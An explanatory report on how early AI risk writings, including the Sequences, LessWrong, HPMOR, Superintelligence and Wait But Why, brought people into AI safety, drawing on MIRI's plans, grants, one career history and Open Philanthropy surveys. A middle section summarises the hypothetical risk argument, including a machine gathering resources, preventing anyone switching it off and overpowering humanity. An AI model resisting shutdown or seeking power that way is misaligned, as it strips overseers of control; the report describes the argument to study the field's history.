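# Early AI risk writings as a source of recruits for AI safety

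## What were the early writings, and who read them?

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Before 2016 it hardly existed as a profession, and much of the writing about it came from a small circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The early writings are the texts on risks from advanced AI that appeared before 2016, and the mailing lists and forums where people argued about them. Some readers later became safety researchers, policy staff, funders or founders of AI laboratories. People disagree about how many of them owe their careers to what they read, and about whether bringing these people in was the most useful thing the early writings did.

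### Mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation, ran an online discussion group for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, including death. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes the Extropians as the movement's libertarian wing. They wanted someone to build artificial superintelligence, a machine far smarter than any person, because they expected it to help them get everything else they hoped for. Bostrom joined the group in 1996 as a graduate student in London. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November of that year. The Singularity is the transhumanists' name for the moment when accelerating technology changes life beyond recognition.

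A second list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), split off from the Extropian one, and its first email dates from 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about future technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and he wanted a place to discuss the most shocking ideas. In *my recollection of how this all got started*, a former member of both lists remembers that the big topic was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as a person in every area, and that members tried to work out whether it would be safe by default.

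Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Between 2000 and 2003, by the same account, Yudkowsky realised that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem, and the institute then moved most of its research to that problem. He wrote "The Singularitarian Principles" and "Coding a Transhuman AI" before this shift, in the first half of 2000.

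### The Sequences, LessWrong and HPMOR

The essays with the largest following were Yudkowsky's, which first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006. He and the economist Robin Hanson were its main authors. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of FHI by one of its researchers, counts the blog among the institute's early outreach. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the blog's theme as the search for more accurate beliefs despite common mental biases such as overconfidence. Yudkowsky wrote for it daily, and his posts, mainly from 2006 to 2009, became the Sequences, thematic series meant to be read in a set order, on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. He argued that a machine would not pick up human values merely by becoming intelligent, so its makers would have to put them in, and that those values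 are too intricate for a short formula.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but he spent years writing about overconfidence. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of these posts, his own research was going slowly and the reasoning of people on the SL4 mailing list had exasperated him, so he began teaching the skills he thought safety research needed, hoping to find and train researchers.

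Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in early 2009 with the Sequences as its initial content. A history on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, dates the launch to February, while the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives early March. LessWrong worked much like Reddit, in that anyone could join, post and comment. At its peak it had over 15,000 pageviews a day, though the number of readers was smaller, perhaps much smaller, because one person could open many pages. Around 2013 the core members began to leave, some to write their own blogs. By 2015 and 2016 activity had fallen so far that some users declared the site dead, and a new team took it over in 2017.

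Meanwhile, Yudkowsky published a serial novel online, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), from 2010 until 14 March 2015. It retells the Harry Potter story with a Harry who knows science and studies magic by experiment. AI has almost no part in the plot, but the novel shares the Sequences' lessons in reasoning, in a form that could appeal to people who would never read an essay on probability.

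### Bostrom's papers and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom wrote for academic readers. His paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?", written in 1997 and published in 1998, estimated that computers would have enough raw power for human-level AI sometime between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg points out that the regular growth of computing power makes such forecasts easier, but they depend heavily on assumptions about the brain, and better algorithms can make them wrong.

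"The Superintelligent Will", a 2012 paper, had more influence on what came later. It set out two claims that people in the small safety community had been discussing informally. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

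*Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, that Bostrom started in 2009. By Sandberg's account, the chapter on AI got out of hand and became its own book. Participants at an FHI conference in January 2011 had an early manuscript, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, spoke there. Oxford University Press published the book in 2014. Bostrom argued that machines might come to improve themselves and quickly surpass human intelligence, an event called an intelligence explosion, and that humanity could cause its own extinction unless it managed the development with care. Khatchadourian did not think the book aimed at deep originality, but thought Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life, including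 the Extropian list.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sold remarkably well for a dense work of philosophy. The Future of Humanity Institute reported it in the top 25 of the New York Times list for nonfiction e-books. The fullest figures come from the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study written for the national exercise that grades British universities on their research and its impact. It reports over 250,000 copies sold and translations into 31 languages by the end of 2020. It also puts the book's reach at more than seven million people, but views of Bostrom's TED talk account for that whole figure, with over 4.8 million on the TED site and over 2.2 million on YouTube, and some of those are repeat views. The university also had every reason to choose the most generous measure. The sales figure is a better guide to readership, though it covers six years and many of those buyers will have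 come to the book after 2016.

Professional AI researchers were generally unimpressed. Khatchadourian found that many prominent ones thought Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's nearer benefits and moral problems, at a time when AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, was one exception, and gave the keynote address at a conference that FHI hosted in 2013. Admirers of Bostrom's book included Elon Musk, Bill Gates, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit. Miles Brundage, later a research fellow at FHI, called it a seminal contribution to several fields, but complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were widespread.

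### Wait But Why

The last of the early writings is *The AI Revolution*, a pair of posts by Tim Urban on Wait But Why, his popular blog of very long, jokey explanations with hand-drawn charts. The first post (Urban, 2015) came out on 22 January 2015, and the second (Wait But Why, 2015) followed within the month. In the second, Urban borrowed Bostrom's picture of life as a balance beam from which a species can fall on one side into extinction or on the other into a kind of immortality. He told readers that superintelligence would probably push humanity off one way or the other. He took his date for AGI from a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in which the median expert gave even odds of AGI by 2040. He then added a rough guess of 20 years to get a date of 2060 for superintelligence.

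The first post had about 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second appeared. Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed MIRI, went through both posts line by line that May. His *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) calls them "probably now among the most-read introductions to the topic" since a 2006 book by Ray Kurzweil. This is an informed guess, as he gave no readership figures. He generally agreed with the posts but corrected many details. For instance, he noted that the most-cited AI scientists in the survey gave a median date of 2050.

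Urban drew on Bostrom and quoted Yudkowsky, so his readers got the older argument secondhand. The audiences also overlapped heavily. Yudkowsky recruited some of LessWrong's first users from SL4, which had come out of the Extropian list, and Bostrom and Sandberg had both been Extropians. Adding up copies, pageviews and shares would therefore count many of the same people several times.

### The argument they had in common

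Most of the early writings argue that a very capable AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that people should start work on the problem long before such a system exists. HPMOR does not make this argument, and the first Extropian and Singularity Institute texts were written before Yudkowsky himself accepted it. The rest word it differently, but the steps are much the same. Machines can in principle become more capable than people. Becoming more capable does not give a machine better goals. A machine with the wrong goal would still have reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, and if it were much more capable than people, they could not stop it.

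Urban's example is Turry, a machine whose job is to write notes in convincing handwriting and which ends up destroying humanity. It does this without malice. Its goal stays the same throughout, and it only gets better at pursuing it.

The case for starting early also assumes that safety has to be built in from the start, which Muehlhauser argued with a story about a computer security expert called Bruce. Someone gives Bruce three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack, or the Earth will be destroyed. Bruce replies that it can't be done, because Windows was built to be easy to use, flexible and affordable, and nobody can add perfect security afterwards. His one chance is that other teams have spent decades designing a secure system from the ground up. MIRI wanted to be one of those teams for AI. Muehlhauser later added a note that researchers disagree widely about whether safety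 has to be built in from the start.

The writers also disagreed about the odds. Muehlhauser wrote that many of the people Urban had classed as merely anxious were 65 to 85 per cent confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Another researcher he knew put the chance of a very good outcome at about 65 per cent, and thought the remaining 35 per cent was enough to justify paying hundreds of scientists to work on the problem decades in advance.

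### The change of paradigm, and why 2016 is the cut-off

From 2013 to 2018 MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics. Its researchers asked what properties a machine would need to act reliably on humane values even as it repeatedly rewrote its own code on the way to superintelligence. They were picturing an agent with a definite goal and a design that its makers understood. AI research moved instead to deep learning, in which engineers train a large neural network on data and nobody writes its goals or reasoning by hand. The large language models that followed are first trained to predict text. Sandberg says the progress of machine learning in the 2010s surprised even insiders. His FHI colleague Eric Drexler argued in 2019, shortly before language models took over the field, that much safety research had relied too heavily on the idea of a single agent with goals, and Muehlhauser had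 already conceded in 2015 that most AI systems of the day were not goal-directed. MIRI itself tried more engineering-heavy directions from 2017, and by 2020 its leaders doubted that its existing research would produce useful results in time. These changes don't refute the shared argument, which does not depend on how a machine is built, but they cast doubt on the value of theorems and research agendas written for a different kind of machine. People therefore ask what the early work was good for, and whether its value lies in the people it brought in.

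This report counts writings up to the end of 2015 as early because machine-learning laboratories began publishing their own safety agendas in 2016. That June, DeepMind and FHI presented a joint paper on how to interrupt a learning system safely. The DeepMind co-author, quoted by the University of Oxford, called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". That overstated the paper's novelty, given what MIRI and FHI had already published, but it may well have looked that way from inside a large laboratory. From then on, machine-learning students could learn about AI safety from their own field's literature without having heard of LessWrong. The cut-off applies to the date of the text, so someone who first read *Superintelligence* in 2019 still counts as a reader of the early writings.

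### Four grades for entry accounts

Sales and pageviews don't show what readers did next. The main evidence for that is the entry account, a person's own public statement of how they came to work on AI safety. People vary widely in how much weight they give the early writings in these accounts, so this report sorts the mentions into four grades.

| Grade | What the person says about the early writings |
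|---|---|
| Main reason | They are why the person took up the work |
| One of several reasons | They mattered alongside other things, such as a friend, a course or a job offer |
| First contact only | The person first met the subject there, but something else led them to work on it |
| Absent | The account does not mention them |

The grades classify what people say influenced them, which may differ from what actually did. Someone may honestly name a book as their main reason for entering the field, even though a colleague would have brought them in a year later anyway. Someone else may have read LessWrong for years and never mention it. Enthusiasm alone receives no grade. For example, a University of Oxford case study includes a public reaction from a reader of *Superintelligence* who wrote that it "makes me want to change fields and work on the control problem", but it does not record whether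 that reader did so.

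## Were the writings meant to recruit, and how did readers become staff?

Yudkowsky hoped the Sequences would bring people into AI safety. In 2011 he said his earlier attempts to get others involved had failed for years. He joked that AI research to save the world would lose out to a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew about biases such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a few victims as about a huge number. He added that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began teaching the basics, though he gave no figures. He saw the teaching as a detour from his own work, and planned to write a book on rationality for a wider audience, study mathematics for at least a year, and then return to decision theory.

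Yudkowsky also recruited more directly. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a hostile article in the online encyclopedia RationalWiki, quotes his advice on how to save the human race. He said that anyone whose greatest talent was inventing the mathematics of AI should come and work for the institute, and that anyone better at investment banking should go to Wall Street and send the institute as much money as they could bear to.

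The evidence about HPMOR is weaker. According to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, Yudkowsky wrote the novel "explicitly as a recruiting tool", but those are the journalist's words. The Wikipedia article *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* gives the broader purpose of promoting the skills he taught on LessWrong and the community that had formed there. The two accounts are compatible, since anyone who joined that community would soon hear about AI. From February 2012 a second website carried the novel with long author's notes. According to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an entry in a fan fiction wiki, Yudkowsky used these notes to promote a brand of nutritionally complete muffins, the Singularity Institute and the new Center for Applied Rationality to the novel's readers.

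Some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's allies thought his novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, was a waste of his time. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was among those who gently told him so, since Yudkowsky was then almost the only person working full-time on AI safety. The page on the novel in a wiki about the blog quotes Alexander's later admission that he had been completely wrong. Alexander cited the novel's hundreds of thousands of readers and its lavish reviews, though neither shows how many people took up safety work.

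### The Singularity Institute's plan

The Singularity Institute was explicit about recruitment. Its *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) includes finding researchers in the first of its three core strategies. Staff were to visit universities, get to know professors who taught relevant subjects, and look for candidates at the Math Olympiad and at TopCoder, a programming contest. They would also recruit supporters through LessWrong. The plan says the rationality community "has been a critical source of funding and talent", and the institute wanted more critical thinkers in the wider world partly so that it could recruit them. It also hoped Yudkowsky's planned books on rationality would reach new audiences, which might include some of the technical researchers it needed.

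If its income stayed level, the institute would invite four to eight more people to become research associates. If its yearly fundraising grew by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for young people who had done very well in mathematics or computing contests. The participants would learn about decision theory and related subjects and try some research, and the best might join the staff.

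MIRI replaced this plan with a set of strategic priorities in 2013, according to a note on the web page that announced the plan, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). The plan is still good evidence of what the institute wanted in 2011, because its staff wrote it at the time, before anyone knew who would join.

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended building a base of supporters who take the long-term future seriously and could provide resources for research, a looser aim than hiring people. The book's most visible early effect was on public discussion. In *Introductions*, his first post as MIRI's incoming director, Soares (2015) credited the success of *Superintelligence* and a conference in Puerto Rico that January with bringing the long-term risks and benefits of AI into the mainstream. He thought years of movement-building by MIRI's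 supporters had also played a large part.

### From reader to colleague

Readers who came to work in AI safety usually started by reading the essays or the novel alone, then posted on LessWrong, met other readers, attended a workshop or summer programme, and got a grant or a job. People could skip steps or take them in another order. By August 2011 the Singularity Institute was reporting that LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and that there were local groups in more than 25 places, including London, New York and Paris. Most readers could therefore not go beyond the website, but those in a large city had a fair chance of meeting someone else who took the subject seriously.

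The institute ran two courses in 2011, Rationality Minicamp and Rationality Boot Camp, and wanted a separate organisation to take over such teaching so that its own staff could concentrate on research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took on this role and ran introductory workshops on reasoning and personal productivity. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on one round of grants from an effective altruism fund, CFAR received an unrestricted grant of $150,000.

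Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought the workshops had helped recruit people. He wrote that many participants arrived as passive members of the community and left with strong social ties to people working on existential risk. He also thought the workshops had made some participants much better at their jobs and had spread good habits of argument. He offered impressions rather than counts, and he disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR was providing operational support to LessWrong, which he ran.

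SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a camp for mathematically gifted school pupils. It closely resembles the olympiad programme that the institute sketched in 2011, though its pupils were years away from any job. Habryka had taken part in several SPARC events and found the pupils ambitious, altruistic and keen to improve their thinking. In July 2019 the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $510,000 to a European version, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), according to Longterm Wiki, a database of grants and organisations.

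Guests at MIRI's research workshops worked on open technical problems, and MIRI could see how well they did. In the summer of 2015 it ran a series of these workshops and worked with CFAR on a summer fellows programme for people who wanted the skills to do alignment research. That June Soares, answering questions online as So8res, listed the measures by which MIRI judged its own success. The first, given with a winking face, was the number of Friendly AIs produced, Friendly AI being the institute's old name for a machine that reliably acts in humanity's interest. The others included the number of people who had attended a workshop, the number of research associates, and the number of outsiders who had produced a technical result. Workshop attendance is a useful measure of activity, but it doesn't show how many guests went on to work in safety.

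MIRI and CFAR later ran the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS) for people who could already program. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing or considering work on the long-term future, and it split the credit for AIRCS and the summer fellows programmes equally between MIRI and CFAR. Habryka was enthusiastic about the workshops in 2019 and expected MIRI to pay for them whether or not CFAR received his fund's grant.

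Readers could also enter the field on a grant instead of a job. In the same 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student who had reviewed mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, posted his own ideas early and asked for criticism. Habryka doubted that Turner's line of research would solve the central problems, but wanted many more people to enter the field the way Turner had. For someone like Turner, public posts could partly substitute for a degree or a reference.

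The published figures are not enough to calculate what these programmes spent per recruit. The clearest record of what happened to participants comes from a later programme, the Icecone fellowship, which Habryka's team ran in December 2021. It invited about 60 promising students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about AI alignment and rationality. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Habryka wrote that many of them went on to work at established organisations, including the UK AI Safety Institute and Open Philanthropy. He gave no figure, and as a fundraiser he had an incentive to report success. The organisers had picked the students through university groups, so many of them may already have been heading for such jobs.

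### One reader's path: Nate Soares

Soares grew up in a village of about 1,200 people. As a teenager, he decided to save the world after a school lesson on how the American government works convinced him that nobody competent was in charge. He spent the following years trying to design a better social system. He studied economics and computer science in Washington, worked on three start-ups, and became a software engineer at Google.

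He tells the rest in his LessWrong post *On saving the world*. In his spare time he was building a website to teach people to think clearly, and while researching it he kept finding the Sequences, articles on one site that expressed his ideas better than he could. At first he read only the parts that matched what he already believed, and he says he took embarrassingly long to read the others.

Yudkowsky's method finally made Soares pay attention. Soares had often tried to explain his political ideas, but people got stuck several steps before the interesting part. In the Sequences he saw Yudkowsky facing the same difficulty and patiently covering subjects that looked irrelevant so that readers would not reject his main idea, the intelligence explosion, out of hand. That idea persuaded Soares that AI was a more pressing problem than his own, and he was shaken that he had never thought about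 existential risk in nearly a decade of trying to save the world.

Before going to MIRI, he spent many months reading and thinking the question through from the beginning, because Yudkowsky's essays had introduced him to the subject and he suspected that this had biased him towards Yudkowsky's view. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions. He was writing for LessWrong by then or soon afterwards, and was still at Google when he wrote *On saving the world*, the last in a series of his posts on productivity.

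Soares attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, received a job offer soon after, and started as a research fellow in 2014. Over the next year he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as the main author, and six of the dozen formed part of the technical agenda that MIRI compiled for the Puerto Rico conference. *MIRI's New Executive Director* (Krakovna, 2015) announced on 11 May that Soares would succeed Luke Muehlhauser, who was leaving for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Soares took over on 1 June, less than two years after he came to share MIRI's view. He later became MIRI's president, the title he is given in *The AI disconnect*, a London Futurists podcast interview.

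His account belongs in the top grade, where the early writings are the main reason. He had the ambition long before he read them, but he credits the Sequences with turning it towards AI. He also wrote the account within about a year of the events, when he could still remember them well. But he wrote it for LessWrong's readers, called it "a rationalist coming-of-age story", and admitted that it left out much of his ordinary life. The dates of the workshop and the job don't depend on how he tells the story. They show that the route worked for a programmer with spare time and a strong existing wish to do something of this kind, but not how many similar readers stopped along the way.

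### Giving HPMOR to olympiad contestants

In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 so that the effective altruism group EA Russia could give printed copies of HPMOR to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. The organisers would award the books as prizes to about 650 young people, at roughly $43 a copy. Yagudin also suggested that CFAR write a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality.

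The fund's managers recommended the grant, and Habryka wrote the case for it. He had observed that a substantial number of leading people in the community, including some of the fund's managers and some of that round's recipients, had joined after feeling a deep connection to HPMOR. He also argued that the novel teaches scientific thinking unusually well. Its characters form hypotheses, test them and discard the ones that fail, and readers can solve the plot's mysteries before the end by using the same methods. He thought Olympiad contestants were an excellent audience because they are very intelligent and still young enough to change their plans. The weakest part of the case was the team, since he didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong recommendation of him. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the book.

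Other effective altruists objected, some strongly. One critic argued that the grant fell short of the movement's promise to rely on evidence and careful analysis. He wrote that if it was meant to attract contestants to effective altruism, there were cheaper books that were actually about the movement, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing, while if it was meant to teach reasoning, olympiad contestants needed that least. He also feared that newcomers who read about the grant would lose faith in the whole movement.

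Yagudin replied that the olympiads would probably not have accepted a book about effective altruism as a prize. The organisers he approached had read HPMOR, which helped persuade them to give out anything at all. One of Habryka's defenders answered the point about reasoning by distinguishing contest mathematics from clear thinking about large, vague questions. He had known fellow students at Oxford who calculated very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that students can learn the missing skill from a novel.

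The two sides also disagreed about whether this was recruitment. Habryka wrote that trying to persuade school pupils to join the community would be actively bad, and that he mainly wanted them to think better and to think about the long-term future. Yet his first piece of evidence was that HPMOR had brought people in, and Yagudin hoped the leaflet, along with SPARC and ESPR, would make up for the book's lack of effective altruism. Fanlore's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes a more direct post from 2022, in which a later supporter of such giveaways expected olympiad winners to pick up some of the movement's values from the novel, then receive emails about effective altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and finally take part in the movement. On that description, the book is the first step in a recruitment campaign aimed largely at teenagers.

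According to the Long-Term Future Fund, a private donor paid instead of the fund, before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to approve the grant. The $43 is therefore the planned price of a book. The price of a recruit would depend on how many of the 650 later worked on AI safety, which neither Habryka nor his main critic tried to estimate.

### Where the route lost people

Some people never got through the essays. In an October 2010 blog post, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, one reader wrote that he had liked Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but had given up on the rest of Yudkowsky's work because it wasn't entertaining enough. Then he spent a day at home sick and happily read ten chapters of HPMOR, the novel his post was named after. The novel could keep readers who had given up on the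 essays, but it left them much further from the argument about AI. Soares noticed that many who did read the Sequences stopped to argue about points two or three steps before the important ones.

The route from reader to staff member also lost readers as LessWrong declined. Habryka wrote on Manifund that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI stopped maintaining the forum around 2012. MIRI had planned to recruit through it only about a year earlier. Habryka blamed outdated software and a lack of moderators for the fall in activity, to about a quarter of its peak before he rebuilt the site. MIRI was also doing less outreach after its turn to mathematics. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it stopped hosting the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that had drawn about 1,000 people and occasionally led a senior researcher to work on AI risk. *Superintelligence*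 was therefore creating new interest while two of the older ways into the field were closing.

Academics were hard to reach by this route. A LessWrong commenter warned the institute that almost no academics believed it was doing high-quality research, which would make it difficult to find candidates through their professors. Another commenter, a doctoral student, doubted the focus on contests. He had met brilliant people at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, but had since found that skill at small, well-defined problems doesn't always carry over to research. He had met equally brilliant people at Google and suggested recruiting there too. Soares was working at Google when he came to his first workshop.

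Readers who got as far as looking for work in the field found few jobs. An extra $500,000 in donations would have paid for only two more full-time researchers at the institute, along with the summer programme and some smaller projects. Money was still a problem in 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had recently left an AI forecasting project. The fund's managers explained that years of scarce funding had kept salaries low, so people whose first job didn't work out often had little to live on while they looked for another. An equally able outsider would have needed a few years to get to know the community and earn its trust.

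By then CFAR was becoming less able to bring people in. All of its founding staff had left, and Habryka had the impression that those who remained were not very excited about the introductory workshops, the part of its work he valued most. Newer programmes taught machine learning instead, including the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which his team founded with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought the bootcamp had done about as much good as Icecone, but he knew of several participants who ended up helping AI companies make their systems more capable.

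## How many people in the field say the early writings brought them in?

Nobody has taken a census of prominent AI safety staff that asks how they entered the field. The invitation to *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing* catastrophic risks from AI leads to a form that matches people to jobs and shares their details with over 100 possible employers and co-founders. The nearest evidence comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In the later one, from 2023, 37 of 329 people (11 per cent) named Yudkowsky's writing among the four strongest influences on their careers, and 12 (4 per cent) named Bostrom's. Both surveys covered a selected group, and not everyone in it worked on AI.

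### Whom Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

The earlier survey ran from September to November 2020. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community, wanted to know what had led people into "longtermist priority work". They meant the work on humanity's long-term future that Open Philanthropy thought most important, such as AI safety, biosecurity, and growing the effective altruism and rationality communities.

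They asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to the adviser's second-favourite organisation to stop some magical force from barring the person from the field for ever.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded (about 90 per cent). That is remarkable for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, though each respondent was offered $200 for themselves or a charity of their choice. But the survey still missed anyone the advisers hadn't recommended. According to *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working towards one. They were also much more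 engaged in effective altruism than respondents to the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire open to the whole movement. The advisers were unlikely to know a machine-learning researcher who had taken up safety after reading academic papers and had no interest in effective altruism.

The survey also favoured people from one period. Rose and Zabel wanted to study recent influences, so they looked mainly for people whose careers had come to seem much more valuable since mid-2017. Many of these people had been around for two to four years before the advisers noticed them, and Rose thinks most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey therefore largely missed the first staff of MIRI and FHI, who were the most likely to have come through the mailing lists and the Sequences. It was also too early to include anyone who joined after language models became famous.

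The team weighted each respondent by the expected altruistic value of their career. One adviser proposed a weight for each of the 217 people, other advisers corrected the weights of people they knew better, and the team averaged the results. Two people with a weight of 10 counted as much as one person with a weight of 20. Most weights were below 100 but a few were much larger, so a handful of people could noticeably change a weighted result. OpenAI, for instance, scored far higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer well. Rose stressed that the weights were guesses. The main results changed little when he left out the roughly 30 per cent of respondents with the lowest weights.

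An unweighted count is the better guide to how many people entered the field through the early writings. But most of the published rankings give more weight to the people Open Philanthropy valued most, so they show which influences mattered to those people.

### Four ways to measure an influence

Answers to a question like this depend on how someone asks it, so Rose measured influence in four ways.

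Respondents first answered an open question that listed no books or organisations. They thought back over their lives since they were about 11, wrote down whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, and chose the four most important items. Their 867 choices ranged from particular conversations to medical school to a naturally altruistic temperament. One measure of an influence is its share of these choices. A looser measure is the share of respondents who mentioned it anywhere in their answers to this question, even if they didn't choose it as one of their four.

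The other two measures came from respondents' ratings of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Rose converted each rating into impact points, giving 10 for helped a lot, 3 for helped, 1 for slightly helped, and the same numbers as negatives for the corresponding hindrances. If someone ticked more than one answer for an item, Rose averaged the points. For example, someone who said that LessWrong had slightly hindered them (-1) but had also helped them (+3) would give it (-1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point.

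To get the weighted score, he multiplied each person's rating by that person's weight and added up the results:

points for an influence = sum, over all respondents, of (weight × average rating)

He then divided this by the total for all influences to get a percentage. In the unweighted version, every weight is 1. On the weighted scale, one strong effect counts as much as ten slight ones, and a different scale could have changed the ranking. For the last measure, which doesn't use the scale, respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most, and Rose calculated each item's share of those choices.

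The list affected the answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw the list, but only 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, and it could see who had written each answer. Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had freely named one organisation, work or group among their top influences but preferred a different one once they saw the list. He could not tell which kind of question was more accurate, and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

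### What the 2020 respondents credited

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few efforts were over 100 times more important than the rest. In the results, the strongest influences had only about 40 times as many impact points as the weakest, and none had more than 10 per cent of the total.

Rose found that seven influences did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. The three authors therefore mattered about as much to respondents as the organisations did. LessWrong was in a second tier with OpenAI and CFAR, which matched the top group on some measures but did worse on others. Respondents were supposed to credit the Sequences to Yudkowsky, not LessWrong, so LessWrong's place reflects what other people wrote there before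 and after its 2017 relaunch. Influences connected with the rationalists also drew more negative ratings than the others, even where their overall effect was strongly positive.

Among the 34 listed influences, written works of all kinds got 20 to 30 per cent of the credit, organisations 60 to 70 per cent, and discussion groups and forums 10 to 20 per cent. When conversations with particular people are also counted, the share for written works falls to about 15 per cent, while organisations get roughly 40, personal contacts 30 and discussion groups 10. This second split comes only from the free choices, because the list of 34 didn't include personal contacts.

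Even the 15 per cent figure overstates how often respondents named something they had read, because it is a share only of the choices that named organisations, works, groups or particular people. Those made up about 38 per cent of the 867 free choices. The rest were things such as a supportive family, an open mind or "the EA community" in general. Books and blogs on any subject, including Singer's on poverty and animals, therefore made up just under 6 per cent of all choices, or about 50. If each of those came from a different person, a little under a quarter of the respondents put any written work in their top four.

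On the other hand, some of the credit that went to organisations may belong to texts. Much of what 80,000 Hours offers is writing on its website, and university groups often hand out books. Someone who read Bostrom and then got a job at FHI might well name the job as the bigger influence. The survey can't separate the effects of the steps that led people into the field, or show that any one of them was necessary.

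### Where they first met the ideas

Rose also read each respondent's account of how they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, which were most often rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. He sorted the answers by source and assigned more than one source to about 15 per cent of them.

Personal contact was the most common source, accounting for about a quarter of respondents. On a broader count, 79 of the 217 first contacts (36 per cent) involved a friend, partner or relative, even if a friend had only recommended a website. Rose credited the friend when the friend had contributed a lot, but credited HPMOR when a friend had mentioned the novel in passing and the respondent loved it and went on to LessWrong. No single person had introduced more than two of the respondents.

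Only 4 per cent first encountered the subject in school or university classes, and fewer did so through Bostrom's work, although he was in the top group for influence. People probably heard about the subject elsewhere and read *Superintelligence* afterwards, when it persuaded them or gave them a better argument for what they half believed. A count of first contacts would miss most of that effect. It could also overstate Yudkowsky's, because someone who discovered these ideas through HPMOR at 15 may have decided to work on AI years later for another reason.

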